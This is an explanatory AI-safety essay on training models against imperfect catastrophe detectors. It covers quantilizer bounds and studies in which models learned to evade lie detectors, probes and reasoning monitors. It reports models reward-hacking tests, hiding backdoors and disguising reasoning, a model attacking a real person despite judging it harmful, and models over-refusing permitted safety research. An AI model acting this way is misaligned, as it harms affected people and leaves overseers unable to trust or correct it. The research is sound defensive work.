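In the table, two rounds of training did much more good than ten, which suggests a different reply to the whole problem. Developers could train against C but limit how far M may move. Let p(y) be the probability that M produces output y before training, and π(y) the probability afterwards. Suppose that training makes no output more than k times as likely:

π(y) ≤ k p(y) for every y

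Adding this up over all the catastrophic outputs that C misses gives

π(missed catastrophes) ≤ k p(missed catastrophes)

If M would have produced one missed catastrophe in a billion outputs before training and k is 10, it will produce at most ten in a billion afterwards. The bound holds whatever C's blind spots are, so developers don't need to know them.

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, designed the quantilizer, a decision rule with this property, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few per cent. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the original distribution, and the expected harm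 is at most ten times as high.

The bound is a worst case, but training against a detector can easily reach it. At the start of the concrete example, about 1% of M's designs were both dangerous and invisible to C. These earn the highest reward, 2, so a quantilizer that ranks designs by the reward they received puts them at the top. Dangerous designs would make up 2% of a 0.5-quantilizer's output, 10% of a 0.1-quantilizer's, and all of a 0.01-quantilizer's. Using C as a filter and resampling would leave only 1.1%, because discarding the flagged 9% makes each remaining design 1.1 times as likely. The same arithmetic applies to MacDermott's procedure. It keeps 18% of models, so undetectably misaligned ones become 5.6 times as common, rising from 9% to 50%.

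Developers already limit training with a KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from a reference model. A comment on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, compares quantilizers to this penalty and says that Taylor's more important contribution was a proof that they are optimal. If all we know about the true harm is that its expected value under the original distribution is within some bound, no other method gets more reward than a quantilizer for the same worst-case harm.

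A KL penalty limits the average change, so a rare output can still become far more likely. Suppose M produces a missed catastrophe once in a billion outputs, and training raises that to one in a hundred without changing the relative frequencies of other outputs. The catastrophe is now ten million times as likely, but the KL divergence being penalized is only about 0.15, compared with 2.3 for a 0.1-quantilizer. The penalty does limit k if rewards are bounded and training finds the exact optimum, but the limit can be very loose. With rewards between −1 and 2 and a penalty of strength β, no output becomes more than e^(3/β) times as likely. That limit is about 20 when β is 1 and about ten trillion when β is 0.1.

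Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, found that Taylor's guarantee applies when an action may be much worse than its measured reward suggests but not much better, which reasonably describes a missed catastrophe. If the hidden part of an action's value could be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only copying the original distribution exactly would be safe. Carey also found that methods which maximise a weighted sum of reward and imitation can have unlimited losses. *When to use quantilization* explains that these methods tend to settle on one fixed action, and all the hidden harm might be in that action.

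Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately misleading rewards. One game rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise that reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat full optimisation on the true score in all three games. But they clearly beat simple imitation only in the hopping game, and only when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those, a pinball game, was the only game of the three that met the conditions for the guarantee. The quantilizers were networks trained on a limited number of examples, so they only approximated the theorem's rule.

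The bound also weakens over a long series of decisions. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a disaster takes ten steps and the bound lets training double the probability of each, the whole sequence can become 1,024 times as likely. Developers would therefore have to apply the bound to M's complete plan for a dam, for instance, instead of to each revision.

The same limit applies to good outputs. If M originally proposes a brilliant flood barrier once in a million attempts, training with k = 10 can raise that to at most once in 100,000. A system trained without the limit would give the city a brilliant barrier far more often, so developers would be under pressure to raise k.

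## Experiments in which models were trained against detectors

Calculations based on payoffs and blind spots show that training against an imperfect detector can produce either honesty or evasion, but they don't predict which will occur in a real language model. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by training models against lie detectors, probes and reasoning monitors. Some of the models became honest, while others learned to evade the detector. The outcome seems to depend mostly on how accurate the detector was, how freely the model could try new answers, how closely training kept it to a reference model, and whether the task rewarded undetected misbehaviour.

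### Training on a lie detector's verdicts

For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example has background facts and a question for a chatbot, a truthful answer, and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the fault and the deceptive one denies it.

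Cundy and Gleave simulated developers who can afford only a few careful labels. Careful labellers recognise and reject lies, but cheap labellers prefer a lie to the truth unless warned. The researchers used 5% of the examples to train a simple lie detector on a model's internal activity, then used the detector to help label the rest. They scored a truthful answer 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1, and these scores determined how often a simulated labeller preferred each answer. The labeller chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected lie about 5% of the time.

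They then trained Llama models of up to eight billion parameters in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the fixed pairs of answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of online reinforcement learning, has the model write several new answers to each question and reinforces those that score best. A reward model, which is a separate network trained to predict which answers the labellers prefer, scores the answers.

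GRPO models lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector's true positive rate was below about 75%, and nearly all of those lies got past the detector used in training. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, a GRPO model lied only 8% of the time. DPO models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic true positive rates, and they lied gradually more as the detector got worse.

DPO's better results may reflect imitation more than honesty. With a detector that caught 82% of lies, the simulated labellers would have preferred the lie in about 17% of pairs, and the DPO model lied in 15% of its answers. The model seems to have learned roughly how often the labellers would prefer a lie, but not which lies they would prefer.

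The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. When the true positive rate was about 70%, GRPO models with a weak penalty lied undetected about 90% of the time, and strengthening the penalty drove deception towards zero. When the true positive rate was about 91%, the penalty made much less difference. But a KL penalty preserves whatever the reference model does. Llama's developers had trained it to be honest, and the same penalty would also have preserved the dishonesty of a dishonest starting model.

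### Why honesty failed sooner than the payoffs predict

If an undetected lie earns a reward of 2, an honest answer 1 and a detected lie −1, honesty should earn more on average whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. Using the labellers' choices instead of these rewards gives almost the same threshold, 34%. Yet the GRPO models became deceptive even when the detector caught about twice that share of lies.

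One likely reason is that the detector had blind spots and the models learned to tell the lies it missed. The trained models' answers fit this explanation. In one model trained against a 57% detector, 93% of the answers were lies, and nearly all scored below the threshold for an alarm. Many still scored much higher than honest answers do, so a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

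But the 75% figure depends on the reward model as well as the lie detector. The policy was trained to maximise the reward model's predictions of what labellers would prefer, rather than being scored by the detector directly. The reward model might overrate lies that the detector would catch, or underrate a rare kind that the detector would miss.

Cundy and Gleave think models were honest at a true positive rate of 91% because the data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn from. When they used a stronger reward model, trained on the payoffs, GRPO models generally lied more at any given true positive rate. Larger models may also learn from fewer examples, so a detector that was good enough in this experiment might not be good enough for them. But lie detectors that read internal activity worked better on larger models. Deception showed no clear trend across models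 of one, three and eight billion parameters.

The study used one dataset, in which lies contradicted text the model had just been given. It didn't measure whether honest answers were otherwise useful, so we don't know whether becoming more honest made the model less useful. GPT-4o labeled which answers were lies, and its labels matched human labels 91% of the time, so a measured lie rate of 8% is hard to distinguish from labeling errors.

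### Mistakes with a pattern

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested directly whether patterned mistakes are worse than random ones. They trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass the tests without solving the problem. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run, though nobody told it to or gave it examples.

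The researchers then penalised answers that a monitor flagged. One monitor was a probe trained on other kinds of data, and the other was a much larger language model acting as a judge. Both had looked accurate beforehand, but the model still learned to cheat in most runs. The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly reversing 10% or 30% of the correct verdicts. These did at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. With 10% of verdicts reversed, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25.

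Researchers rewarded a model for writing detailed, accurate biographies, and it learned to invent facts. A probe for detecting fabrications became less reliable during this training. It had caught 68% of the fabrications in the data used to train the probe, but it caught only about 30% of those that emerged during the model's training.

Ordinary accuracy tests also did not show which judges would stay accurate when a model was trained against them. Four judges scored about equally well before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during it. The trained model solved 19.4% of test problems when the judge was GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% when it was the weaker Qwen3 235B.

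Training a model against one detector can also make other detectors less accurate, including any that developers keep out of training as an alarm. In three runs, the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy on the model's answers, and three other judges not used in training lost 30% to 34%. All four were language models reading the same text, and they seem to have shared many weaknesses.

Wong and colleagues found no penalty strength that solved the problem. Light or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating, while heavy ones stopped more of it but encouraged evasion. When the penalty rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs at the heaviest setting ended with the model producing only wrong answers. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of similar methods, compares penalties with screening, which drops flagged answers from training. Penalties prevented more cheating than screening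 did, but they damaged coding ability more when the monitor was inaccurate.

Combining several changes worked better. The researchers made the monitors more sensitive, used easier problems, and either chose a more capable judge or screened answers instead of penalising them. On a medical task where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, these changes reduced such agreement to the level of a model trained without that incentive. On the biographies, the improved judge eliminated the extra fabrication, but the improved probe helped only slightly. No method in the study stopped the cheating completely without reducing performance.

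### Changes inside the model

*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) classifies the results of training a model against a deception probe. The model may become honest. It may learn an "obfuscated policy", in which it still cheats but writes answers that the probe scores as honest. Or it may develop "obfuscated activations", in which its internal activity changes so that the probe no longer detects the deception.

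This experiment also used programming problems, and the model could cheat by writing the expected test answers into its program. The model became honest when both the KL penalty and the penalty for triggering the probe were high enough. The probe penalty encouraged obfuscated policies, whereas the model's internal activity drifted during reinforcement learning with or without the penalty.

That drift can ruin a probe even when developers have kept it out of training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites the same study's finding that, after training that never used the probes, their average AUC was 0.376 outside the kind of data they had learned from, with large differences between models. AUC is the chance that a probe gives a random deceptive answer a higher score than a random honest one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

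The information was probably still there in some form. In its own experiments, *The Truth Was Never Gone* found that probes trained only on cases where the model complied honestly got the answers almost exactly backwards on deceptive cases, but probes trained on a mixture of both separated truth from falsehood perfectly. Developers could therefore train a new probe, but they would need examples they already knew were deceptive.

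Taufeeque and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning puts no direct pressure on a model's internal activity, but critics reply that a long enough run will still reinforce undetected lies. This objection is serious because each run in Wong and colleagues' coding experiment generated 102,400 answers, so even an undetected lie that came up once in 10,000 answers would be reinforced about ten times. However, the objection is mainly about obfuscated policies, which Taufeeque and colleagues had already found.

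Wong and colleagues dispute the claim about internal activity. In their runs, the model first learned to cheat in ways that the probe had never recognised. Its internal activity did not shift to lower the probe's scores further until cheating had become common, and the shift tended to be larger when the penalty made up more of the reward. The two results may be compatible, since the proof rules out only direct pressure, and changing what a model writes also changes the weights that produce its internal activity. Screening removed the shift, though the model still found ways to cheat.

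The researchers trained a more specialised probe on cheating from three earlier runs. It prevented cheating when they repeated those runs and suppressed it in seven new ones, but in the new runs the model's internal activity shifted about as much as it had with the ordinary probe. Developers who looked only at behaviour might not have noticed that the probe was becoming less reliable.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) ran their probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could raise its score only by changing what it wrote, not by shifting its internal activations. They trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to retract or correct claims that a probe had marked as probably false. The full system hallucinated (stated falsehoods as fact) 58% less than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model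 making fewer mistakes in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves.

The reward probes still worked after training, even on the trained model's own activity. The model also made as many factual claims as before, so it had not simply become vague. The probes cost about $3,800 in computing for the first 300 steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the large model that would otherwise have checked the facts. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training might produce evasion. Their task also gave the model an easy honest option, since it could earn a reward by retracting a claim it couldn't support.

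*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that Goodfire, which ran the study, has since reproduced the method on Silico, its training platform.

### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor detected an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. The model continued to cheat, but its chain of thought stopped showing the intention.

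Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, proposed a way to predict when this will happen. They compare the behaviour encouraged by the reward for the final answer with the behaviour encouraged by the reward for the reasoning. OpenAI's rewards were in conflict, because the model could earn more by cheating but lost reward for reasoning openly about it. The framework predicts that such conflicts make reasoning less informative, while rewards that support each other or are unrelated are much safer. In experiments, conflicting rewards did reduce how much a monitor could learn from the reasoning, though models also had difficulty optimising both.

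Training only against monitors that can't see a model's reasoning reduces the risk that the model will learto disguise that reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) found that this precaution doesn't eliminate the risk. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may also start writing safe-looking reasoning. Because its answer follows from its reasoning, training can also reinforce innocent-looking reasoning that makes a safe-looking answer more likely. The study's summary, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, reports that two countermeasures made reasoning easier to monitor in two of three settings without reducing performance.

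Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* is more encouraging. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve programming problems while hiding a backdoor, a deliberate flaw that a particular input would trigger. They first trained it on examples of reasoning that had passed a monitor, then rewarded it for avoiding detection. They also told it how they would evaluate the results. An output monitor received only the finished code, without comments, while a reasoning monitor received the full response, including the model's reasoning.

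Sonnet learned to get past either monitor when it trained against that one alone. It used longer reasoning to write backdoors that were better hidden from the output monitor, and it learned to make obvious backdoors sound harmless to the reasoning monitor. Longer reasoning stopped helping it succeed when either monitor could raise the alarm.

This result contrasts with that of the language-model judges that lost accuracy together. Anthropic's two monitors used different evidence, so an explanation that misled one never reached the other. The contrast suggests that adding detectors helps much more when they use different evidence, but it doesn't establish this, because the models and tasks also differed.

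Anthropic warns that its experiments used several orders of magnitude less computing power than real reinforcement learning, so they don't show that training against reasoning monitors is safe in production. The experiments also found only that extra reasoning didn't help models plant backdoors undetected, not that backdoors were completely absent. A handful of flawed problems made some backdoors easy to create, even by accident.

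Developers who rely on a model's reasoning face a further problem if they accidentally train against it. Redwood Research points out that misleading reasoning could make bad behaviour look like an honest mistake. A new model that learns from an older model's reasoning might also learn to conceal things in the same way.

### Making honest work pay

Nanda argued that a weak detector may be good enough if a model has an honest way to do well. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a simple version of this idea with a checker that never catches the misbehaviour. They asked small models whether a program was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to give an input that made the program fail, and it received a reward of r if the checker confirmed the failure. A model that answered "correct" received b without a check, so bluffing on a buggy program was always rewarded.

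If honest attempts succeed with probability p and each success earns a reward r, they earn pr on average, so training should favor honesty when pr is greater than b, the reward for bluffing. One of the coding models began with p = 0.735, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b. The researchers tested this rule in seven combinations of models and tasks, covering coding, logic puzzles and school mathematics. In every run where pr was greater than b at the start, the model did not collapse into lasting bluffing.

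Below that point, the result depended on how quickly the model improved. Training against the checker raised p by making honest attempts more successful, sometimes enough to break even before the model stopped making them. To test this explanation, the researchers compared these runs with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. In nine matched pairs below the break-even point, five of the models trained against the checker ended up mostly honest, but all nine lottery models collapsed. A payoff calculation made before training can therefore be too pessimistic if the model gets better at honest work.

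It can also be misleading in the short run. Learning to answer "correct" for working programs, where that was the right verdict, made the models bluff more often on buggy ones. In the coding runs where pr was only 25% greater than b, honesty fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended.

Training with a much larger reward for bug reports (pr three times b) led two coding models to report bugs that weren't there. They recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training.

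Wong and colleagues found something similar when they made problems easier to solve honestly. On hard problems, which the model could initially solve about 20% of the time, it learned to cheat in every unmonitored run. On an easier set, which it could initially solve 49% of the time, it learned to cheat in 60% of unmonitored runs. This suggests that a developer may sometimes gain more by improving the task than by improving the detector.

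### The experiments side by side

The table compares the main experiments. In all but the one with fixed examples, the model wrote new answers during training and could discover new ways to misbehave.

| Experiment | Detector | Limit on change | Reward for undetected misbehaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, online learning | Probe, from weak to very accurate | KL penalty, varied | Twice the reward for honesty | Over 85% lies below a true positive rate of about 75%; mostly honest above 90% or with a strong KL penalty |
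| Lies, fixed examples | Same probe | KL penalty, varied | Labels often favour undetected lies | Under 25% lies at realistic true positive rates |
| Coding, Taufeeque and colleagues | Deception probe | KL penalty, varied | Cheating passes the tests | Honest when both penalties are high enough |
| Coding, real monitors | Accurate beforehand, with patterned errors | Fixed KL penalty | Cheating passes the tests | Most runs cheat |
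| Coding, simulated monitors | 70% or 90% accurate, with random errors | Same KL penalty | Cheating passes the tests | As good as or better than real monitors |
| Correcting false claims | Probes on a frozen copy | Not varied | Honest retractions also earn rewards | 10% fewer hallucinations from the trained model alone |
| Hidden backdoors | Output and reasoning monitors together | Not varied | Direct reward for undetected backdoors | Longer reasoning brings no advantage |
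| Bluffing about bugs | Never catches a bluff | Not varied | Depends on the payoffs | No lasting collapse when honest attempts initially pay more |

Accuracy helps, but the table doesn't support a single safe true positive rate. A detector with a 70% true positive rate failed in the lie experiment when the KL penalty was weak, while a simulated monitor with 70% accuracy did well in the coding experiment. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because they measure different things, and the experiments also differed in their rewards and in the errors the detectors made.

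The amount of exploration is the hardest factor to judge. In the small arithmetic experiment reported in *Linear Probes Add Little for Verifiable Reward Hacking*, a model learned lazy and obvious ways to cheat. It almost never produced a well-hidden cheat, so training had almost no hidden cheating to reinforce. A longer run or a more capable model might have found one. Exploration also matters when a model writes training data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found that a model with enough attempts could write data that passed a safety screen and still made another model misaligned.

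A KL penalty also has to be strong enough to prevent evasion. Wong and colleagues used one in every run and still saw models evade the detector, while in the lie experiment a stronger penalty made a mediocre detector usable. Cundy and Gleave question whether strong penalties will remain practical, because developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak ones.

### From small models to catastrophes

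Small models and artificial tasks are enough to show that evasion can happen, because this takes only one clear example. The coding experiments provide several in which nobody had asked the model to cheat. They also show that a detector's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards.

Successful experiments provide much weaker evidence about catastrophes. Wong and colleagues repeated each of their experiments ten times. If none of ten runs learns to cheat, the true chance of a run doing so could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Several studies also call a model honest when it still misbehaves fairly often. An 8% rate of lying is a great improvement on 93%, but an 8% rate of catastrophe would be far too high.

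The tested behaviours were also common enough for training to reward or penalise, whereas a catastrophic proposal might never come up in training. The researchers could recognise evasion because they had tasks with known answers or an independent way to check them. A developer who had only C would see fewer flags whether the model had become safer or had learned to evade C. This is a particular problem for harms that take years to appear, since nobody can quickly check whether C was right not to flag a proposal.

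The size of the models is another source of doubt. In February 2026, FAR.AI, a safety research group, held a workshop on deception for about 25 researchers. According to *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026), one group thought testing a lie detector on a model with two billion parameters was probably useless, while others still saw value in results from a model with seven billion. Most of the experiments in the table used models with one billion to 12 billion parameters.

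More capable models may also behave well for reasons that small ones rarely have. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took two checkpoints from the development of OpenAI's o3 and gave copies of each opposite beliefs about whether a grader rewarded honesty or completing the task. The early checkpoint lied at a similar rate either way, but the later one's rate depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. If M's honesty depended on its beliefs about C in the same way, M might pass every test against C and start lying once it believed that C was no longer checking.

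The workshop also voted on whether new papers about lie detectors should have to report what happens when someone trains against the detector. Two participants called this essential, five thought it would be nice to have, and nine wanted to drop it, with several arguing that it was a separate research question. One suggestion was that authors should at least say whether they claim their detector is safe to train against.

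## Recognising failure and producing good behaviour

Even if the model M cannot evade the catastrophe detector C, and C has no blind spots, the argument holds only if M is also useful, which C does not measure.

### What a catastrophe detector lets through

If developers trained M only to lower the average value of C(M(x)), M could get a perfect score by answering every request with a blank page. Training would then stop changing M, because no other answer could score better. Developers would need a second objective to train M to be useful.

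Real models sometimes behave a little like this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with the research. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) later found that newer models refused much less often. A sabotage detector could not have rewarded that improvement, because it passes both refusals and good work.

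Let V(y) be how useful an output y really is, and S(y) the score that developers can measure, such as a rating from engineers who read the proposal. With C as a constraint, developers train M to

maximise S(y) subject to C(y) = 0

An oracle makes the constraint exactly right but does not bring S closer to V. Suppose the city's engineers give a barrier proposal 7 out of 10 when it lists the high maintenance costs and 8 when it omits them. Neither version is catastrophic, so M learns to omit the costs. Goodhart's law applies to S as it would without C, except that C limits how bad the result can get.

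M can also end up aiming for the highest risk that C allows. Suppose developers decide they can tolerate at most a 1% chance of a barrier collapsing in its lifetime, so C flags any design above that, and M earns a higher score for cheaper designs. Removing concrete saves money but raises the risk, so the best-scoring design that C passes will have a risk just under 1%. M will choose that design every time, even if one ten times safer would cost only slightly more.

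An assistant with bad aims could use the same freedom deliberately. It could recommend the second-best contractor on every project, or slant each report slightly towards a policy it favours, and a perfect catastrophe detector would flag none of it. Current models already produce bad work that is far less severe than a catastrophe. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and mislabelling. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its own written reasoning.

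Developers could lower the threshold until C also flagged biased reports and mediocre designs. But C would then have to evaluate outputs against what people want from a flood barrier, as well as check whether they would kill people. Assuming that such a detector is reliable comes much closer to assuming that alignment is already solved.

### How little a verdict teaches

Suppose developers had this better judge, which passes an output only if it is both useful and safe, and suppose one candidate in a trillion qualifies. If M generated candidates at random, it would need about a trillion tries on average to find a good one. At a thousand tries a second, that would take about 32 years.

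The search is slow because each rejection rules out only one candidate. Singling out one item among a trillion takes about 40 bits of information, since 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion. Forty yes-or-no answers would be enough if each one eliminated half of the remaining candidates. But rejecting a single candidate provides only about 1.4 trillionths of a bit, and it doesn't indicate what to try instead.

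M can find a working design far faster if the judge gives more information. Suppose a barrier has 12 parts with ten options for each, and only one of the trillion possible designs works. If the judge only accepts or rejects the whole design, M can do no better than try them one after another. If the judge instead reported how many of the 12 parts were right, M could change one part at a time and keep each change that raised the count. It would need at most nine changes per part, or 108 in all.

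Real training, however, is far from blind. M has already learned from much human engineering, and if one in ten of its proposals is good, a judge that only accepts or rejects is enough to find a good one in about ten tries. A network also generalises, so rejecting one design with thin walls makes other thin-walled designs less likely. The trillion-to-one case therefore applies to tasks that M can hardly ever do already, rather than to routine work. Those tasks include much of what people hope to get from very capable AI, and if M never produces a good answer to one during training, even a perfect judge has nothing to reward.

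### Is checking easier than producing?

Alignment researchers have long disagreed about how the difficulty of checking work compares with that of producing it. Christiano thinks checking is usually easier, while John Wentworth thinks people rely on this idea far too much. They argued about it online in connection with a plan to have AI systems write proposals for solving alignment and humans assess them.

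Wentworth asked readers to imagine all the possible ten-page documents that a human evaluator would consider good proposals. He expects any further complicated requirement to shrink the number of candidates exponentially, because the space of possible documents is so large. Actually being good is such a requirement, so nearly all the proposals that look good would be bad.

Another participant gave illustrative numbers. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct. A system that picked a promising-looking proposal at random would be right once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. More careful checking would help, and the participant guessed that as few as 2¹⁵⁰ proposals might still convince Christiano after five years of study. But that would leave about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) convincing proposals for every correct one.

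Christiano replied that the same count applies to proposals written by people, yet their convincing work is not almost all worthless. He preferred to think about delegating the job to sociopathic humans, who would happily deceive the evaluator if that were easier than doing good work. He agreed that deception would obviously be easier when evaluations are short. When they are long and equally well-informed critics point out holes, he thought good work would quickly become easier, though this would depend on the kind of work.

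Wentworth answered that a person writing a proposal can examine the thinking behind it and trust that process, not just the finished document. People can also explain their thinking to others, and a whole train of thought is harder to fake than a conclusion. He expected this protection to be much weaker for an AI, because its real reasoning might be so unlike a human's that it could produce a fake explanation more easily than a true one that people could follow.

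Christiano thought that how well people can evaluate arguments about alignment must affect whether delegation works. He thought it was obviously wrong to treat evaluation as no help until it was nearly perfect, since a judge who is twice as good should help at least somewhat. The exchange ended with Wentworth agreeing that this was the crux of their disagreement.

Checking something can be easier or harder than producing it. Checking a proposed factorisation of RSA-2048 is far easier than finding one. But writing a program that stops is easy, while no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. Checking can be harder because the checker has to deal with whatever it receives, while the producer can choose something simple. This matters for C because M chooses what C has to judge.

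The exchange also covered cryptography, a harder case. Christiano thought there was basically no question that recognising a good cipher is easier than inventing one. Another participant pointed out how long it took people to learn what to check for, and guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth of the effort that went into discovering the kinds of attack it had to resist. Even now nobody can prove that AES is secure. The participant suggested that if people ever learned to recognise a secure cipher with certainty, finding one would be trivial compared with the work that came before.

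If checking is much easier than producing, a reliable detector is a realistic goal, but most of the work of alignment would remain after building it. If checking is nearly as hard as producing, a detector is much harder to get, but building one would complete most of that work. Christiano's view therefore makes C more plausible, while the point about ciphers makes it more valuable.

Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth argues that if this method works for AI, humanity will probably survive anyway, so research should concentrate on the ways this method could fail. It fails if the first serious mistake is irreversible, or if nobody notices a problem. He thinks that training on human approval makes the second danger worse, because it rewards systems for hiding problems. An oracle would help a great deal,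 since it would detect every catastrophic output. But engineers would still have to find and fix every lesser problem themselves.

### Good judgement and bad conduct in one system

An incident in July 2026 gives reason to doubt that a system able to recognise bad behaviour will avoid it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted to attack a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

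In the technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its working record with a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before a harmful step and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real, uninvolved person and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the target and the limits of the test.

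After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But even with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

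Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to continue. It often reasoned that its target was part of the simulation, on grounds that did not support this. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured that conclusion. In other cases, whether the target was real was never considered. Among the models that attacked, between 11% and 57% of the records contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm, depending on the model.

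The researchers offer another possible explanation, that Anthropic's alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They could not test this without details of the training. They tested only cybersecurity tasks, and models may act differently when they suspect a simulation. Still, given the same summary, the model answered soundly in one case and attacked in the other, so it could evidently make a judgement that it did not act on.

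The finding does not refute the original argument, in which developers, not M, act on C's verdicts. It also suggests a simple filter. Developers could pause M before a risky step, ask a separate copy whether the step would harm anyone, and block it if the answer is yes. This would usually have stopped Mythos 5 when the copy had most of the 16 additional pieces of evidence, but usually not when it had only the original summary, because the model tended to answer wrongly until it had about four of them.

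A detector that reads the model's reasoning can also be misled by it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic believes its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in the British test.

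The institute also ran 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind on eight models. Mythos 5 carried an attack through to the final stage in 60% of runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, so a detector of only completed attacks would give both a perfect score. But when Opus 5.5 held back, it mainly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models that hold back for practical reasons might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5's record is not conclusive either, because recent Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment.

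### What to do after a detection

Suppose a catastrophe detector catches an AI system planning something catastrophic. Developers can block that plan, but they still want a system that works, and the detector does not provide a way to build one.

The obvious response is to penalise the plan in training. A common objection is that this may only teach M to scheme less visibly, without removing the cause. One critic of plans to automate alignment research calls this problem more or less the central difficulty of alignment, because engineers cannot improve a method by trial and error if they cannot tell whether the last trial worked. The critic thinks the natural response to early scheming is to stop.

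A model could not hide a catastrophic plan from a perfectly reliable detector. But it could still keep its aims and either wait for a situation that training does not cover or pursue them through harm too small for the detector to flag.

Besides penalising bad behaviour, developers can look for whatever in the training environment rewarded it. If M ignored its instructions because its training tasks rewarded success however it was achieved, developers can add tasks where the correct response is to stop and report that the goal can't be reached. Anthropic identified two recurring faults in a set of security incidents involving its models: a tendency to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. That diagnosis is much more useful to developers than a count of alarms, and it came from people studying the records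 rather than from a detector's score.

Developers can also discard the flagged output, leave it out of the training data, shut down the copy of M that produced it, or scrap the whole model. Scrapping the model is the safest choice, but developers learn the least from it unless they keep the model for study and find out what went wrong.

A third possibility is to train M on a stated principle. In the original version of Anthropic's constitutional AI, a model answered a provocative request, criticised its own answer against a written principle, and rewrote it. Researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. This addresses the weakness of a bare rejection by giving the model an example of what it should have done. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which is similar, a copy of the model reasons about written safety rules while answering, and developers train the model on the reasoning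 and answers so that it will apply the rules without a reminder.

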